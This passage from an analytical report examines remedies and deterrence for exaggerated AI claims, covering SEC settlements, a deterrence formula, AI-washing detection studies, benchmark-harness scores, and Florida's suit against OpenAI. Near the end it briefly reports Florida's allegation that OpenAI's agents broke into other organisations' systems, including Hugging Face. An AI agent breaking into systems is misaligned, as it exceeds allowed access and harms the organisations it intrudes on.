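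AI cases are still a small share of these suits, about 16 of roughly 200 in 2025. Alston & Bird found that defendants won at least part of every motion to dismiss it reviewed, but investors can still proceed after a partial loss. A judge may throw out the vague statements and let the suit continue on the specific ones, as happened with Upstart's claim of a "significant advantage".

Suits fail early largely because of the Private Securities Litigation Reform Act of 1995. It requires plaintiffs to set out facts that give rise to a strong inference of intent, and it usually stops them from demanding the company's documents until the judge has ruled on the motion to dismiss. Plaintiffs therefore usually have to set out facts about what executives knew before they can read the executives' emails. The January 2023 message at Presto is the kind of evidence a plaintiff needs, and it became public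 because the SEC had investigated. Without an investigation or a former employee willing to talk, a shareholder might never learn that such a message existed.

Proving the loss is another obstacle. If the investor who paid $20 sells at $22 before anyone learns the truth, there is no loss to recover, although the $20 price was just as inflated. If instead the company reveals its human workers on the same day it reports a bad quarter, and the price drops from $20 to $11, an expert has to separate the two causes, for example by showing that $6 of the $9 fall came from the truth about the AI and $3 from the bad quarter.

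Even investors who clear all these obstacles tend to recover little. Securities class actions of all kinds typically settle for less than a tenth of the losses that the plaintiffs' experts estimate, which would be under 60 cents of the $6, and lawyers' fees come out of that. Insurers usually pay most of the settlement, so it has little effect on the executives. Most of the AI suits from 2025 are probably too recent to have paid anyone, so it is hard to say whether they will do better. Private suits are therefore a poor way to repay investors, though the threat of one may still lead a company's lawyers to remove a claim from a press release.

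### Predictions about AI

The Private Securities Litigation Reform Act of 1995 protects many predictions. A public company sued by its shareholders is not liable for a forward-looking statement if it labelled the statement as forward-looking and gave meaningful warnings about what could go wrong. Even without warnings, the shareholders must prove that the speaker actually knew the prediction was false.

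Presto's claim that its product eliminated human order taking was about the present, so no warning would have protected it. If Presto had said that it expected to eliminate human order taking within two years, and listed the reasons it might not, a private suit would probably have failed. A phrase like "on track to eliminate human order taking" both makes a prediction and implies that current progress is good. A shareholder would do best to challenge the implied claim about progress, using the company's numbers from the time of the statement.

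The legal protection for predictions covers much of what AI companies tell investors, because they often describe what their models will soon do. Some courts have read the law to protect a prediction that comes with good warnings even if the speaker knew it was false. Others disregard a warning that something might go wrong if it already has. In those courts, a company whose AI needs a person for every order would not be protected by a warning that its AI "may sometimes require human support".

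The protection applies only to private suits, so the SEC and prosecutors can still bring cases over dishonest forecasts. It doesn't cover companies that file no reports with the SEC, such as Nate, or statements made in an initial public offering.

### Letting defendants deny it

Delphia, Global Predictions, Rimar and Presto all settled without admitting or denying the SEC's findings, and had to promise never to deny them publicly. Since 1972 the SEC had refused to settle with anyone who accepted a sanction while denying the allegations. It ended that policy on 18 May 2026 and announced in its *Rescission of Policy Regarding Denials in Settlements of Enforcement Actions* (2026) that it would not enforce the promises in existing settlements either. Delphia may now claim publicly that it used its clients' data, although it told examiners in 2021 that it had not.

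In July 2026 the investment adviser Deccan Value Investors publicly rejected the findings of a settlement it had signed in August 2022. It said it had acted lawfully and had settled only to avoid legal expenses and distraction (Halloran 2026, *After SEC Rescinds No-Deny Policy, Investment Adviser Disputes Allegations from Prior Settlement*). The case did not involve AI, but companies that settled AI cases could issue similar denials. An investor who looks up an old AI settlement may now find two accounts of what happened, and no court has examined the evidence for either.

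The SEC argued that the policy had achieved little. If a defendant broke the promise, the agency could only ask to reopen the case, and it knew of no instance in which it had done so. This argument is weak because the threat of reopening a case can deter defendants even if the SEC never acts on it. Deccan kept quiet for nearly four years and spoke up within two months of the repeal, which suggests that the promise had held it back.

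The free-speech case against the policy is stronger. A defendant who couldn't afford a trial had to settle, and under the old policy could then never say publicly that the SEC was wrong, even if it was. Judge Jones, who later wrote the *Intuit* ruling, said in 2022 that "a more effective prior restraint is hard to imagine" (quoted in Gibson Dunn's *Undeniably Deniable*, 2026). A prior restraint is a government ban on speech before anyone has spoken. The policy also meant that the public heard only the SEC's account of those cases.

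Defendants who settled with the SEC promised not to deny its allegations publicly, but they did so in exchange for ending the case, and they could still dispute the facts in lawsuits that didn't involve the SEC. The federal appeals courts in New York and San Francisco both upheld the policy of requiring this promise. The San Francisco court added that the SEC could not silence people to protect public confidence in its work, but had a legitimate interest in being able to prove its allegations in court if the defendant denied them. The Supreme Court declined to take up that case on 29 June 2026, according to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Powell v. SEC* (2026).

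Bloomberg Government's *SEC ‘Gag Rule’ Cancelation Removes a Settlement Bargaining Chip* (2026) points out that the SEC did not list the First Amendment among its formal reasons for the repeal, though Atkins did praise speech critical of the government. The ABA Journal's *Supreme Court rejects bid to review SEC’s rescinded ‘gag rule’* reports that the defendant's lawyers in the San Francisco case warned a later SEC could bring the policy back overnight.

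In the meantime, the SEC may reach more settlements, because some defendants refused to sign the promise, and investors could get money sooner. To help those settlements correct false claims, the SEC could ask for a narrow admission of fact. Delphia had already told examiners that it never used client data, and repeating this in the settlement would have given clients most of the information they needed. Companies resist such admissions, and the SEC rarely insists. Former chair Mary Jo White pledged in 2013 to rely less on settlements without admissions, but they remained standard practice, according to the Miami Herald.

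More detailed findings would help too. Coates Lear, a former SEC enforcement attorney, thinks the agency may include more specifics now that it expects denials, according to Bloomberg Government's *SEC ‘Gag Rule’ Pullback Leaves Room for Harsh Settlement Terms*. A company can easily dismiss a finding that it "overstated its AI", but Presto would find it much harder to dismiss the dated messages, the percentages and its own corrected filings.

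A company that denies the findings also takes a risk, because the denial can be a new claim about what its AI can do. If Presto were still raising money from the public and announced that its AI had always taken the orders by itself, the SEC could sue over that statement too.

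## Estimating whether other companies are deterred

The sanctions described so far fell on companies that were caught, but most companies that exaggerate their AI will never hear from the FTC or the SEC. A remedy affects those companies only if they expect something similar to happen to them, and the effect depends on how likely they think that is and how much it would cost.

### How large a sanction has to be

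Economists treat a false claim as a bet. Call the extra profit from the claim *g*, the chance of getting caught *p*, and the total that a caught company pays *S*. The sanction deters a company that cares only about money when

*p* × *S* > *g*

To deter a false claim, the sanction *S* must be larger than the gain *g* from the claim divided by the probability *p* of a sanction. If a claim earns $10 million and one such claim in ten leads to a sanction, the sanction must exceed $100 million.

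| Chance of getting caught | Sanction needed to outweigh a $10 million gain |
|---|---|
| 100% | $10 million |
| 50% | $20 million |
| 10% | $100 million |
| 5% | $200 million |
| 1% | $1 billion |

Refunds count towards *S*, but they can't deter anyone by themselves. If a company has a 10% chance of being caught and would then have to return the $10 million but pay nothing more, it expects to keep $9 million. For *S* to reach $100 million, the FTC would need another $90 million in civil penalties. That would take about 1,700 violations at the $53,088 maximum, and the FTC can rarely ask for penalties for a first offence.

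The gain from a false claim is the revenue from sales that an honest advertisement would not have made, minus the cost of serving those customers. The sanction is what the company actually pays, so Air AI's $18 million judgment counts in the formula as $50,000, plus whatever the ban costs its owners.

The formula also fails for sellers with little money. If a seller's owners have a total of $2 million, they can't lose more than that, so with a 10% chance of being caught, no fine will deter a claim that is worth more than $200,000 to them. A judgment of $180 million would deter them no more than one of $18 million. Catching such sellers more often would help, and so would bans and prison, which don't depend on how much money the owners have.

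### What the formula leaves out

A company that gets caught may lose customers too. If the bad publicity would cost it $40 million, the sanction in the first example needs to be only $60 million. But bad publicity is a stronger deterrent for companies with a reputation to protect. Someone who sells reseller licences over the phone can just register a new company.

Personal liability matters because the person who approves a claim is not the one who pays the company's fine. Suppose an executive expects a $500,000 bonus if the claim lifts sales. A fine on the company may cost the executive almost nothing, but an industry bar that reduces their future earnings by $6 million outweighs the bonus even at a 10% chance, because the expected loss is $600,000. The SEC (2026) says that two-thirds of the standalone cases it filed in the year to September 2026 charged at least one individual, and it presents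 this as a way to maximise deterrence. (Standalone cases are new ones, as opposed to follow-ups to an earlier conviction or order.)

Companies pay legal costs even if an investigation finds nothing. A 20% chance of an investigation that costs $3 million in lawyers' fees adds $600,000 to the expected cost of a false claim. The same risk adds nearly as much to the expected cost of an accurate claim that sounds too good to be true, so legal costs may also discourage honest advertising.

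Honest error is harder to fit into the model, because a company that believes its own claim doesn't think it is taking a risk. A company might see a 20% chance that its accuracy claim, worth $200,000 in profit, is false. It could test the claim for $30,000 and drop it if it fails.

Suppose that authorities punish only false claims and catch one in ten. A sanction of just over $2 million then deters a company that knows it is lying, but it won't persuade this one to run the test:

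- If it doesn't test, it expects to earn $200,000 minus 20% × 10% × *S*.
- If it tests, it expects to earn 80% × $200,000 minus the $30,000 fee, or $130,000.

Testing pays only when *S* exceeds $3.5 million. Preventing careless claims can therefore take a larger sanction than preventing lies.

The FTC's substantiation rule changes this calculation, because a company that skips the test risks the sanction in every case, not just in the 20% where the claim is false. *S* then needs to exceed only $700,000, which is a strong argument for requiring proof in advance. The argument still assumes that somebody at the company makes this calculation, and Delphia's welcome emails, which continued after the firm had admitted the truth, suggest that this doesn't always happen.

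### How often authorities act

DLA Piper counted thirteen FTC cases between 2024 and May 2026, or between five and six a year. Cox was the thirteenth, and there doesn't appear to have been a fourteenth by early December, though a small settlement is easy to miss. Fleischaker's broader count would put the rate at more than a dozen a year.

The SEC brings many more cases, but the number has fallen quickly. The figures below come from the SEC and from two law firms' reviews, WilmerHale's *Numbers Tell a Story, Just Not This One* (2026) and Gibson Dunn's *Securities Enforcement 2026 Mid-Year Update* (2026).

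| Year to 30 September | All SEC actions | Standalone | Money ordered | Returned to investors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 583 | About 430 | $8.2 billion | $345 million |
| 2025 | 456 | 303 | $17.9 billion, or $2.7 billion as adjusted | $262 million |
| 2026 | 348 | 235 | $1.1 billion | $731 million |

The adjustment for 2025 removes the judgments in one very large old fraud case and sums that defendants had already paid elsewhere.

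These totals cover everything the SEC polices, including insider trading and misleading accounts, and only a few of the cases concern AI. Even those are hard to count. In May 2026 the SEC sued a Texan, accusing him of raising about $12.3 million from some 150 investors, partly by promising that AI trading bots would earn them huge returns. According to Gibson Dunn's summary of the complaint, he spent at least $6.2 million on himself and used about $5.5 million to pay earlier investors. The case involves a false claim about AI, but it is also a Ponzi scheme that would probably have worked with another technology in the sales pitch.

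### How many companies overstate their AI

To estimate the chance of getting caught, we need to know how many false claims there are as well as how many cases. Researchers usually approach this by comparing what companies say about AI with what they invest in it. *Detecting Corporate AI-Washing via Cross-Modal Semantic Inconsistency Learning* (Wen and Guo, 2026) cites a 2025 study by Li that did this for American companies, measuring investment by research spending and AI patents. Li found a large gap between talk and investment in about 10.8% of company-quarters (one company in one quarter). Two studies of Chinese companies put the share at 12% to 15%.

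Suppose the United States has 4,000 listed companies, so that about 430 of them show such a gap at any time. A gap doesn't prove that a company is making a false claim. If one in ten of the 430 is making one, and authorities bring three cases a year against listed companies, each of those 43 companies has about a 7% chance of getting caught in a given year. If half of the 430 are making false claims, the chance falls to 1.4%. For a claim that earns $10 million a year, the sanction needed to deter it then rises from about $140 million to about $720 million. Nobody can say whether current penalties are anywhere near adequate without knowing which share is closer to the truth.

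Wen and Guo's data allow an estimate for China. They cover 88,412 company-quarters between 2019 and mid-2025, from 4,892 companies listed on the mainland. The Chinese securities regulator had confirmed AI-related disclosure violations in 1,247 of these company-quarters, or 1.4%. Between 12% and 15% had a gap, so there was roughly one company-quarter with a confirmed violation for every ten with a gap. The estimate is crude because some confirmed violations may fall in quarters without a measured gap, and many of the gaps may be harmless.

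Wen and Guo first screened for companies that were in the top 25% of their industry for talk about AI and in the bottom 25% for investment in it. The screen picked out 21,847 company-quarters, or 24.7% of the total. For that to be right, nearly all the companies that talked most about AI would have to be among those that invested least. That is hard to believe, and the screen probably worked differently from its description.

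Comparing what companies say about AI with what they invest in it can also wrongly flag some companies and miss others. A company that buys good AI from a supplier may have no AI patents and little research spending, so it would seem to be exaggerating. Presto developed its own speech system, so it might have passed this test even though workers abroad were typing in the orders.

Li, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *The Spillover Effects of Peer AI Rinsing on Corporate Green Innovation*, measure the wording instead. They used a language model to sort the sentences about AI in Chinese annual reports from 2006 to 2024 into two groups. Substantive sentences have checkable content, such as the revenue from AI products. Descriptive sentences state plans or ideals, such as a commitment to develop AI vigorously. Each company's score is its share of descriptive sentences, so a company with eight out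 of ten scores 0.8, and they presume that a higher score means more AI washing.

American law does almost the opposite, treating vague enthusiasm as puffery and a false number as grounds for a lawsuit. Presto's claim that over 95% of orders went through without intervention would count as substantive and improve its score. A measure like this may help show how empty corporate reports are, but it reveals little about deception.

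Li and colleagues also simulated a market and found that a combination of policies improved it. Simulated companies respond to penalties as the programmers decided, so the result can show what follows from the assumptions but not whether any real company has been deterred.

Wen and Guo cite other researchers who found that exaggerated AI claims cluster just before companies issue new shares, when a higher share price raises the most money. This finding is more useful to an enforcer because, if it is right, *g* is largest at a predictable time, when an authority with few staff could check claims.

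Better detection can also reduce the fine needed to deter false claims. In a trial with 14 regulatory analysts, reports generated by Wen and Guo's software cut case review time by 43% and raised the rate at which the analysts identified real cases by 28%. If the chance of getting caught also rose 28%, from 10% to 12.8%, the sanction needed to deter a $10 million claim would drop from $100 million to about $78 million. WilmerHale expects the SEC's new Office of Super Intelligence and Analytics to spot anomalies earlier, which would also lower the sanction needed if companies know about it.

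### What older advertising cases can tell us

Economists have studied FTC advertising cases for decades. None of the studies below concerns AI, but they help estimate the cost of a damaged reputation and the profit from a false claim, which outsiders can't easily see.

Some studies look at share prices. They usually compare a company's return around an announcement with the return expected given how the rest of the market moved. If the market rises 1% while the company falls 4%, the abnormal loss is 5%, or $100 million for a company worth $2 billion. Higgins and McChesney, in *Why wonder bread lost no dough*, note that earlier work, such as a 1981 study by Sam Peltzman, found large losses of this kind when the FTC accused a company of false advertising. But when the FTC announced a case and its settlement together, the price did not fall.

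Higgins and McChesney argue that investors react little when a company settles because many of the claims the FTC challenges don't matter to buyers, so the company loses little by dropping them. Investors may also have marked the shares down earlier, after hearing about the investigation. Companies that fought their cases did lose value around the time of the complaint, an adverse ruling by the administrative judge and the final order.

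Workado, IntelliVision and Cox all settled before the FTC announced anything, so these results suggest the announcements did them little damage. The explanation about unimportant claims fits AI less well, since people who buy a text detector surely care how accurate it is. We can't use share prices to measure the damage to companies like Workado and Air AI, which have no traded shares. Still, the studies are a reason not to rely on reputational damage to make up the difference between a small payment and the sum the formula requires.

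*Did the Federal Trade Commission's Advertising Substantiation Program Promote More Credible Advertising?* (Sauer and Leffler, 1990) comes closer to measuring an effect on companies that the FTC never accused. When the FTC adopted its substantiation rule in the early 1970s, it also stepped up enforcement. Sauer and Leffler looked at how much companies advertised, which media they used, what media companies were worth and how well new competitors did. Their reasoning is presumably that advertising becomes more valuable when buyers trust it more, and that unknown companies can then win customers more easily. They concluded that the programme had made advertising more credible.

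This is encouraging for the proof requirements in orders like Workado's, but the evidence is indirect. The rule and the extra enforcement began together, so the study can't separate their effects, and much else changed in the 1970s. The FTC also had far more cases then than the dozen or so it has brought over AI. A similar study today might test whether small, unknown AI vendors find it easier to sell to buyers who once dismissed all such claims as hype.

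Sales data are more informative about how much companies gain from false claims. Economists used household purchase records for four products whose health claims had led to FTC consent orders: Kellogg's Frosted Mini-Wheats, Dannon's Activia yogurt and DanActive drink, and the supplement Airborne. They compared market shares before and after the FTC's public statements and found that demand fell significantly, even after accounting for prices, advertising and competitors' reactions. The false claims had evidently been increasing sales. Part of the fall may have been a reaction to the bad publicity rather than to the loss of the claim, so it could overstate the gain.

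The same approach would work for an AI subscription, but new sign-ups are the better measure because existing customers often keep paying out of inertia. Suppose a detector gains 400 subscribers a month while it advertises 98% accuracy and 250 a month after it stops. If each pays $49 a month for five months, the claim was bringing in 150 × $245, or $36,750 a month, which is $441,000 over a year. At a 10% chance of getting caught, and ignoring the cost of serving the extra customers, the sanction would have to exceed $4.4 million to deter the company, whereas Workado paid nothing.

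### Why fewer cases would not prove deterrence

The number of cases is the number of violations multiplied by the share that authorities pursue. Suppose companies make 200 false claims in a year and authorities pursue 10% of them, which gives 20 cases. If there are 10 cases the next year, companies may have halved their false claims, or authorities may have halved the share they pursue.

The SEC's total number of cases fell by 40% in two years, and the agency's own decisions explain a good deal of that. Its chair, Paul Atkins, argues that rewarding staff only for bringing cases discourages them from dropping weak ones, and the agency closed 1,095 matters without action in fiscal 2025. Gibson Dunn also points to turnover in the leadership of the enforcement division, which had three leaders in twelve months. WilmerHale reports that the division's leaders don't judge its success by the number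 of cases. DiResta describes a White House instruction for the FTC to review investigations that might burden AI innovation. That review could reduce the FTC's count without making any company more honest.

Cases also come well after the claims they concern. Cox began selling Active Listening in 2023 and the FTC announced its case in May 2026, so this year's count partly reflects claims companies made three years ago. The count can rise even when deterrence is working. If false claims fall from 200 to 150 but better software lets authorities pursue 16% of them instead of 10%, the number of cases rises from 20 to 24.

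The number of companies that mention AI in their filings is no better a measure. Wen and Guo report that the number of listed Chinese companies mentioning AI in their quarterly earnings communications grew by more than 380% between late 2022 and mid-2025. When that fashion passes, the number will fall whatever regulators do. Companies may also switch to another term, such as "intelligent automation", or make their claims elsewhere. Wen and Guo describe companies that keep cautious language in their annual reports and exaggerate in investor-day videos and on social media.

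Also, the companies that stop mentioning AI may be the honest ones. Suppose 300 companies out of 1,000 mention AI in their filings, 60 of them falsely. After a well-publicised fine, 100 honest but nervous companies delete the word. Mentions fall by a third, but the number of false claims stays at 60, so the share of AI claims that are false rises from 20% to 30%.

### A study that could detect deterrence

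A better study would count unsupported claims and compare companies that had a new reason to fear enforcement with similar companies that didn't. The SEC announced its first AI-washing cases in March 2024, against two investment advisers, Delphia and Global Predictions. The FTC launched its own sweep, Operation AI Comply, that September. So for about six months, advisers had a new warning from their regulator that sellers of AI writing software, for example, did not.

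Researchers could take saved copies of both groups' websites from before March and from the end of August, and list every checkable claim about AI. Reviewers who don't know each page's date would then judge whether the company had published any support for the claim, and test a sample of the products. Suppose the share of companies with an unsupported claim falls from 20% to 12% among advisers and from 18% to 16% among software sellers. Both groups improved, perhaps because the fashion changed, but advisers improved by 6 points more, which is the estimate of deterrence.

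With 300 companies in each group, the margin of error on that estimate would be about 8.5 points either way, so the result could easily be chance. With 1,500 in each, the margin would be under 4 points. Following the same companies over time would narrow it somewhat. There may not be 1,500 advisers that advertise AI, which is one reason a study like this could miss a real effect. Researchers would also need to check that the two groups had followed parallel trends before March. If advisers were already dropping such claims faster than the other group, the difference can't be attributed to the SEC's cases.

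An authority could get a clearer answer with an experiment. Suppose FTC staff find 1,000 companies with AI claims that look unsupported, far more than they could investigate. They send a random half a letter describing the law and a recent case, then check all 1,000 websites six months later. If 30% of the companies that got a letter have removed the claim or published evidence for it, against 20% of the others, the 10-point difference is well outside the margin of error of about 5 points.

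A letter addressed to a company is a stronger warning than a news story about another company's fine, so the experiment would probably overstate the effect of ordinary publicity. But it could also compare remedies. Half of the 500 letters might describe a case in which the seller paid refunds, and the other half a case in which the owners were banned from selling that kind of product. With 250 companies receiving each version, the FTC would need to see a difference of about 8 points to be fairly sure that one deterred more than the other.

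## Remedies against the developers of the most capable AI models

An FTC warning letter might worry a small vendor, but lawyers at OpenAI, Anthropic or Google would learn nothing new from it. These frontier developers, which train the most capable general-purpose AI models, differ from Air AI and Cox in ways that change which remedies make sense.

The developers of the most capable AI models can afford to refund their customers if a court orders it, and their account records show who those customers are. Their products also work, so an investigator won't find people secretly writing the answers. The disputes are about how often a model is right, how it achieved a benchmark score, and whether it is as safe as the developer says.

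Refunds are therefore as hard to calculate as they were for Workado's detector. If a chatbot gets 80% of tax questions right instead of the advertised 90%, a subscriber who mostly uses it to write emails may have lost almost nothing. For many of these claims, requiring a correction is easier to justify than requiring a payment.

### GPT-6.2 Astra's two scores

In November 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra became the first model to score 100% on ARC-AGI-3, a reasoning test. ARC Prize, the organisation behind the test, verified the result. But it earned that score on a set-up adapted for OpenAI's models. On the standard set-up it scored 70.3%, according to an ARC Prize statement that Zvi Mowshowitz quoted that month in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*.

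A set-up, or harness, is the software around the model. It can determine how each problem appears to the model, what the model can write down between steps and how long it may work. A good harness can greatly improve a model's results without changing the model.

Both scores are true, so an enforcer can't simply order OpenAI to delete one as false. Workado's evidence didn't fit its claim, but OpenAI has proper evidence for the 100% score. The question is what readers take "100% on ARC-AGI-3" to mean. An engineer who plans to build a custom harness may find the higher score more informative. A customer who uses an ordinary chat window might reasonably assume that the score describes the product as sold. The standard score is probably the better guide for that customer, though neither set-up is the same as a chat window.

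Which model is ahead also depends on which scores are compared. Mowshowitz reported in another November post that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scored 79% on the standard set-up. OpenAI's model trails Claude by 8.7 points when both use the standard set-up, but its best score is 21 points above Claude's standard one. A claim to have "the highest score on ARC-AGI-3" could therefore be literally true and still mislead a buyer choosing between the two.

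The obvious remedy is to make the seller state the conditions next to the number; a footnote wouldn't be enough. The claim could read, "100% on ARC-AGI-3 with a set-up adapted for our models; 70.3% on the standard set-up." This adds one line of text and removes nothing that an honest advertiser would want to keep.

An order covering benchmark claims should also require the developer to disclose how many times it ran the test. If a model has a 70% chance of solving each of 100 tasks, its score will vary from run to run with a standard deviation of about 4.6 points (the square root of 0.7 × 0.3 ÷ 100). If the developer runs the test ten times and publishes only the best result, that result will be about 77% on average, although the model is no better. This can happen without anyone lying, because a marketing team may simply choose the highest score.

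The Workado order already requires a company to consider all its relevant evidence, which would cover the nine lower scores. An order against a frontier developer could also require it to publish the model version, the set-up, the number of runs, and the standard score where one exists alongside every benchmark score. Outside organisations such as ARC Prize could then repeat the test, a safeguard that Workado's customers never had.

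### Copilot and the productivity claim

In June 2025 the NAD, the advertising industry's own review body, reviewed Microsoft's advertising for Copilot, its AI assistant for office work. Microsoft had claimed that 67% of users said they were more productive after six weeks, 70% after ten weeks and 75% after more than ten weeks. The NAD accepted that users had said so, but found that the survey measured how productive people felt, which was not good evidence for the objective gain the advertising implied. It recommended that Microsoft drop the claim or make its basis clear.

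People are not very good at judging whether AI makes them faster. In early 2025, METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, ran a randomised trial in which 16 experienced software developers completed 246 tasks. They took 19% longer when they were allowed to use AI tools, but afterwards believed the tools had made them about 20% faster. AI tools have improved a lot since then, so the 19% probably tells us little about today's products. The developers' misjudgment of their own speed is still a reason to ask for measurements.

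The NAD also looked at what Copilot could do in different Microsoft programs. Microsoft used the name for several tools with different abilities. One of them, Business Chat, could not produce documents the way Copilot in Word or PowerPoint could. The NAD recommended that Microsoft disclose this limitation clearly. Microsoft disagreed with some of the NAD's conclusions but agreed to follow the recommendations.

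The NAD's review did not require Microsoft to pay a penalty or compensate its customers, but it addressed the exact words at issue without anyone having to prove that Copilot doesn't work. That may be about as much as a remedy can usefully do for a claim that is true in one sense and misleading in another.

### Florida's suit against OpenAI and Sam Altman

On 1 June 2026, Florida's attorney general, James Uthmeier, sued five OpenAI companies and chief executive Sam Altman in the circuit court of Highlands County. The Next Web's *Florida becomes the first state to sue OpenAI* says the suit goes further than any earlier government action against the company because it seeks to hold Altman personally liable. Uthmeier sued weeks before OpenAI was expected to file for a stock market listing.

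The state makes ten claims. Four rest on Florida's law against deceptive and unfair trade practices, and the others include negligence, defective design, fraudulent misrepresentation and public nuisance. Most of Florida's complaint concerns harm to users and the people around them, including suicides and a mass shooting at Florida State University in April 2025. The deception count lists five things that the state considers false or misleading:

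- that ChatGPT is safe to use;
- that it can carry out complex tasks, although OpenAI knew that it often gives inaccurate answers;
- that it has human characteristics, which Florida says OpenAI implies by having it use "I" and emotional language;
- that OpenAI tests it adequately for safety;
- OpenAI's failure to warn people of its dangers.

Only the claim about complex tasks is a capability claim in the ordinary sense. To support it, Florida points to advertisements in which ChatGPT helps run a 2,000-acre farm and a family tamale business, and to posts that encourage people to use it to manage their healthcare. It also quotes OpenAI's statement that its ChatGPT agent "notably surpasses human performance" on realistic data science tasks, and Altman's description of GPT-5 as a "team of Ph.D. level experts in your pocket". The state says the advertisements don't mention that ChatGPT can be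 wrong.

Florida's evidence on this point is weaker than its evidence on safety. It cites an international study in which AI chatbots made errors or misrepresented the news in around 45% of answers about world events. The study covered several chatbots, so 45% is not ChatGPT's own rate, and it did not test data science or farming. Florida could win on the claim about human performance only by showing that OpenAI's test was bad or that readers took it to cover more than data science. Altman's remark about experts is closer to the boasts that courts dismiss as puffery, although "Ph.D. level" is easier to check than "magical". OpenAI can also answer that ChatGPT's window has long carried a notice that it can make mistakes, but it is doubtful that the notice corrects the impression left by an advertisement seen elsewhere.

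Florida seeks nearly every remedy available under state law. It wants a permanent injunction against misrepresenting ChatGPT's risks, and another against collecting data from children under 13 without their parents' consent. It also asks for damages (including triple and punitive damages), restitution, disgorgement, and a civil penalty of up to $10,000 for each wilful violation. Under Florida law, "wilful" includes cases where the company should have known that its conduct was deceptive. The FTC could not fine OpenAI for a first offence of this kind, which gives the state an advantage.

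OpenAI's responses have mostly addressed the allegations of harm. A spokesperson listed its protections for minors, including a tool that predicts a user's age and parental controls, according to Law360's *Florida AG Sues OpenAI, Says ChatGPT Is Aiding Violence* (2026). OpenAI also said its models had repeatedly encouraged the suspects in two shootings to seek real-world support, according to an Associated Press story carried by the radio station Country Classics 103.1. In separate private suits over the Florida State shooting, the company has argued that a chatbot isn't liable when criminals use factual information and that ChatGPT is not a product, as Law360's *OpenAI Asserts ChatGPT Not Liable For 'Third Party' Crime* reports. The argument that ChatGPT is not a product might help OpenAI against Florida's claims of defective design, but it wouldn't help against the deception claims, because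 Florida's deceptive practices law covers services as well as goods.

### The fight over the court and the September motion

OpenAI first moved the case to a federal court in Fort Pierce, where Judge Aileen Cannon was to oversee it, according to WQCS's *OpenAI lawsuit lands in Fort Pierce federal court before Judge Aileen Cannon* (2026). Florida had tried to prevent this by disclaiming any federal claim in its complaint and citing the federal children's privacy law only to show that breaking it is also unfair under Florida law.

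The tactic worked, and in September the federal court sent the case back to state court. It held that state consumer claims do not give it jurisdiction merely because they rest on a violation of federal law, as Mealey's *Judge Sends Florida's Suit Against OpenAI Back To State Court* (2026) reports. This is the latest known ruling in the case, and it decided only which court will hear it. Other states now have a model for keeping similar suits in their own courts.

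On 28 September, Uthmeier asked the state court for a temporary injunction, an order that would bind OpenAI while the case continues. Stan (2026), in *Stop calling it safe*, lists what the state wants. OpenAI would have to:

- stop developing new AI models without independent safety guardrails;
- keep minors in Florida off ChatGPT;
- stop collecting data from children under 13 without parental consent and other safeguards;
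- stop misrepresenting ChatGPT's safety, reliability and accuracy;
- stop ChatGPT from prolonging conversations to keep users engaged, and curb its human-like manner, including first-person language.

Florida's attorney general argues that OpenAI can't properly regulate its own technology, according to *Florida asks for order to halt ChatGPT development* (Walker and Lotz, 2026). The state's lawyers also used Altman's public support for slowing down AI against OpenAI, writing that he and the company "have asked the government to tie them to the mast". As evidence, they cited incidents in which OpenAI's agents had allegedly broken into other organisations' systems, including the AI platform Hugging Face.

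These incidents are strong evidence about safety, but they give no reason to think OpenAI overstated what its models can do, because an agent that breaks into a well-defended system is, if anything, more capable than OpenAI advertised.

The clause on misrepresentation is the closest to the orders against Workado and accessiBe, but it is much vaguer. Florida's rules of court require an injunction to describe what it forbids in reasonable detail, and an OpenAI copywriter couldn't tell from "stop misrepresenting accuracy" whether the advertisement with the farm can run. A judge who wanted to grant this part could require evidence for every claim about performance on a named kind of task, and a statement of the error rate next to any claim about health.

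The clause on new models is hardly a remedy for a false claim, because the supposed danger of OpenAI's next model would be the same if the company said nothing about safety. A Highlands County judge may also hesitate to decide how a California company trains its models everywhere. OpenAI would probably raise a free-speech defence against the ban on first-person language.

Digital Policy Alert (2026), which tracks technology regulation, still listed the motion as under deliberation in mid-November. The misrepresentation clause has an advantage over the rest because OpenAI could comply with it in a few days and, if Florida later loses the case, will have lost little more than some advertisements.

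### Safety claims need different proof

EPIC's *Florida Sues OpenAI and Sam Altman* (2026) praises Florida for applying existing consumer law to AI. The law treats false statements about safety much like false statements about ability, but the two involve different evidence and harm different people.

A refund helps a buyer who loses money or time by relying on a false capability claim. A false safety claim can injure people who never used the product, such as the victims of the Florida State shooting. Their losses are unrelated to the price of a subscription, and the buyer may have received good value.

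An enforcer would also have to check different kinds of safety claims in different ways. OpenAI's statement that "ChatGPT helps keep teens safe by default" is partly a claim about results. An investigator could test it by opening accounts as a teenager, holding a few thousand conversations about self-harm and drugs, and counting the dangerous replies. A claim that a model went through adequate safety testing is about the company's own conduct, so checking it requires internal records. The statement that safety is "core to our mission" is almost impossible to check, but it may add weight to more specific promises nearby, as "electronic miracle" did for the television antenna.

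The developer should have to report the risk over a period of normal use as well as the rate per conversation, because small rates add up. Suppose a developer truthfully says that 99.99% of its chatbot's conversations with teenagers contain nothing dangerous. A teenager who has ten conversations a day will have 3,650 in a year. If each carries an independent 1 in 10,000 risk, the chance of at least one dangerous reply that year is about 31%. A parent who reads "99.99% safe" would probably expect a much lower risk.

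Florida's allegation about testing is more specific. According to PPC Land (2026), the state says that OpenAI planned months of safety evaluation for GPT-4o but cut it to about a week to release the model one day before a Google announcement. The state also quotes an employee as saying that the company planned the launch party before knowing whether the model was safe to launch. If OpenAI told the public that it had tested the model adequately, the testing schedule and the company's emails would be better evidence than any number of chats. The allegation is unproven, and a company might do a great deal of good testing in a week.

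Nobody outside the company could have discovered this by using ChatGPT, whereas a rival or a nonprofit can check a benchmark score. Remedies for false claims about testing therefore have to give someone access to the company's test records, through an order or a lawsuit. Otherwise the public has to rely on employees to disclose what happened.

### California's law on catastrophic risk

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53), which took effect in January 2026, deals directly with one kind of safety claim. It applies to developers that train a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, and it puts heavier duties on those with annual revenue above $500 million.

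These large developers must publish a framework that explains how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks. The law then forbids two sorts of false or misleading statement, if the falsehood is material:

1. No frontier developer may make one about the catastrophic risk from its models or about how it manages that risk.
2. No large frontier developer may make one about whether it is following its own published framework.

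Good-faith statements that were reasonable in the circumstances are exempt. The civil penalty applies only to the large developers and is up to $1 million per violation, depending on how serious the violation was. Only the state's attorney general can sue for it. The law gives customers no refund for a false statement.

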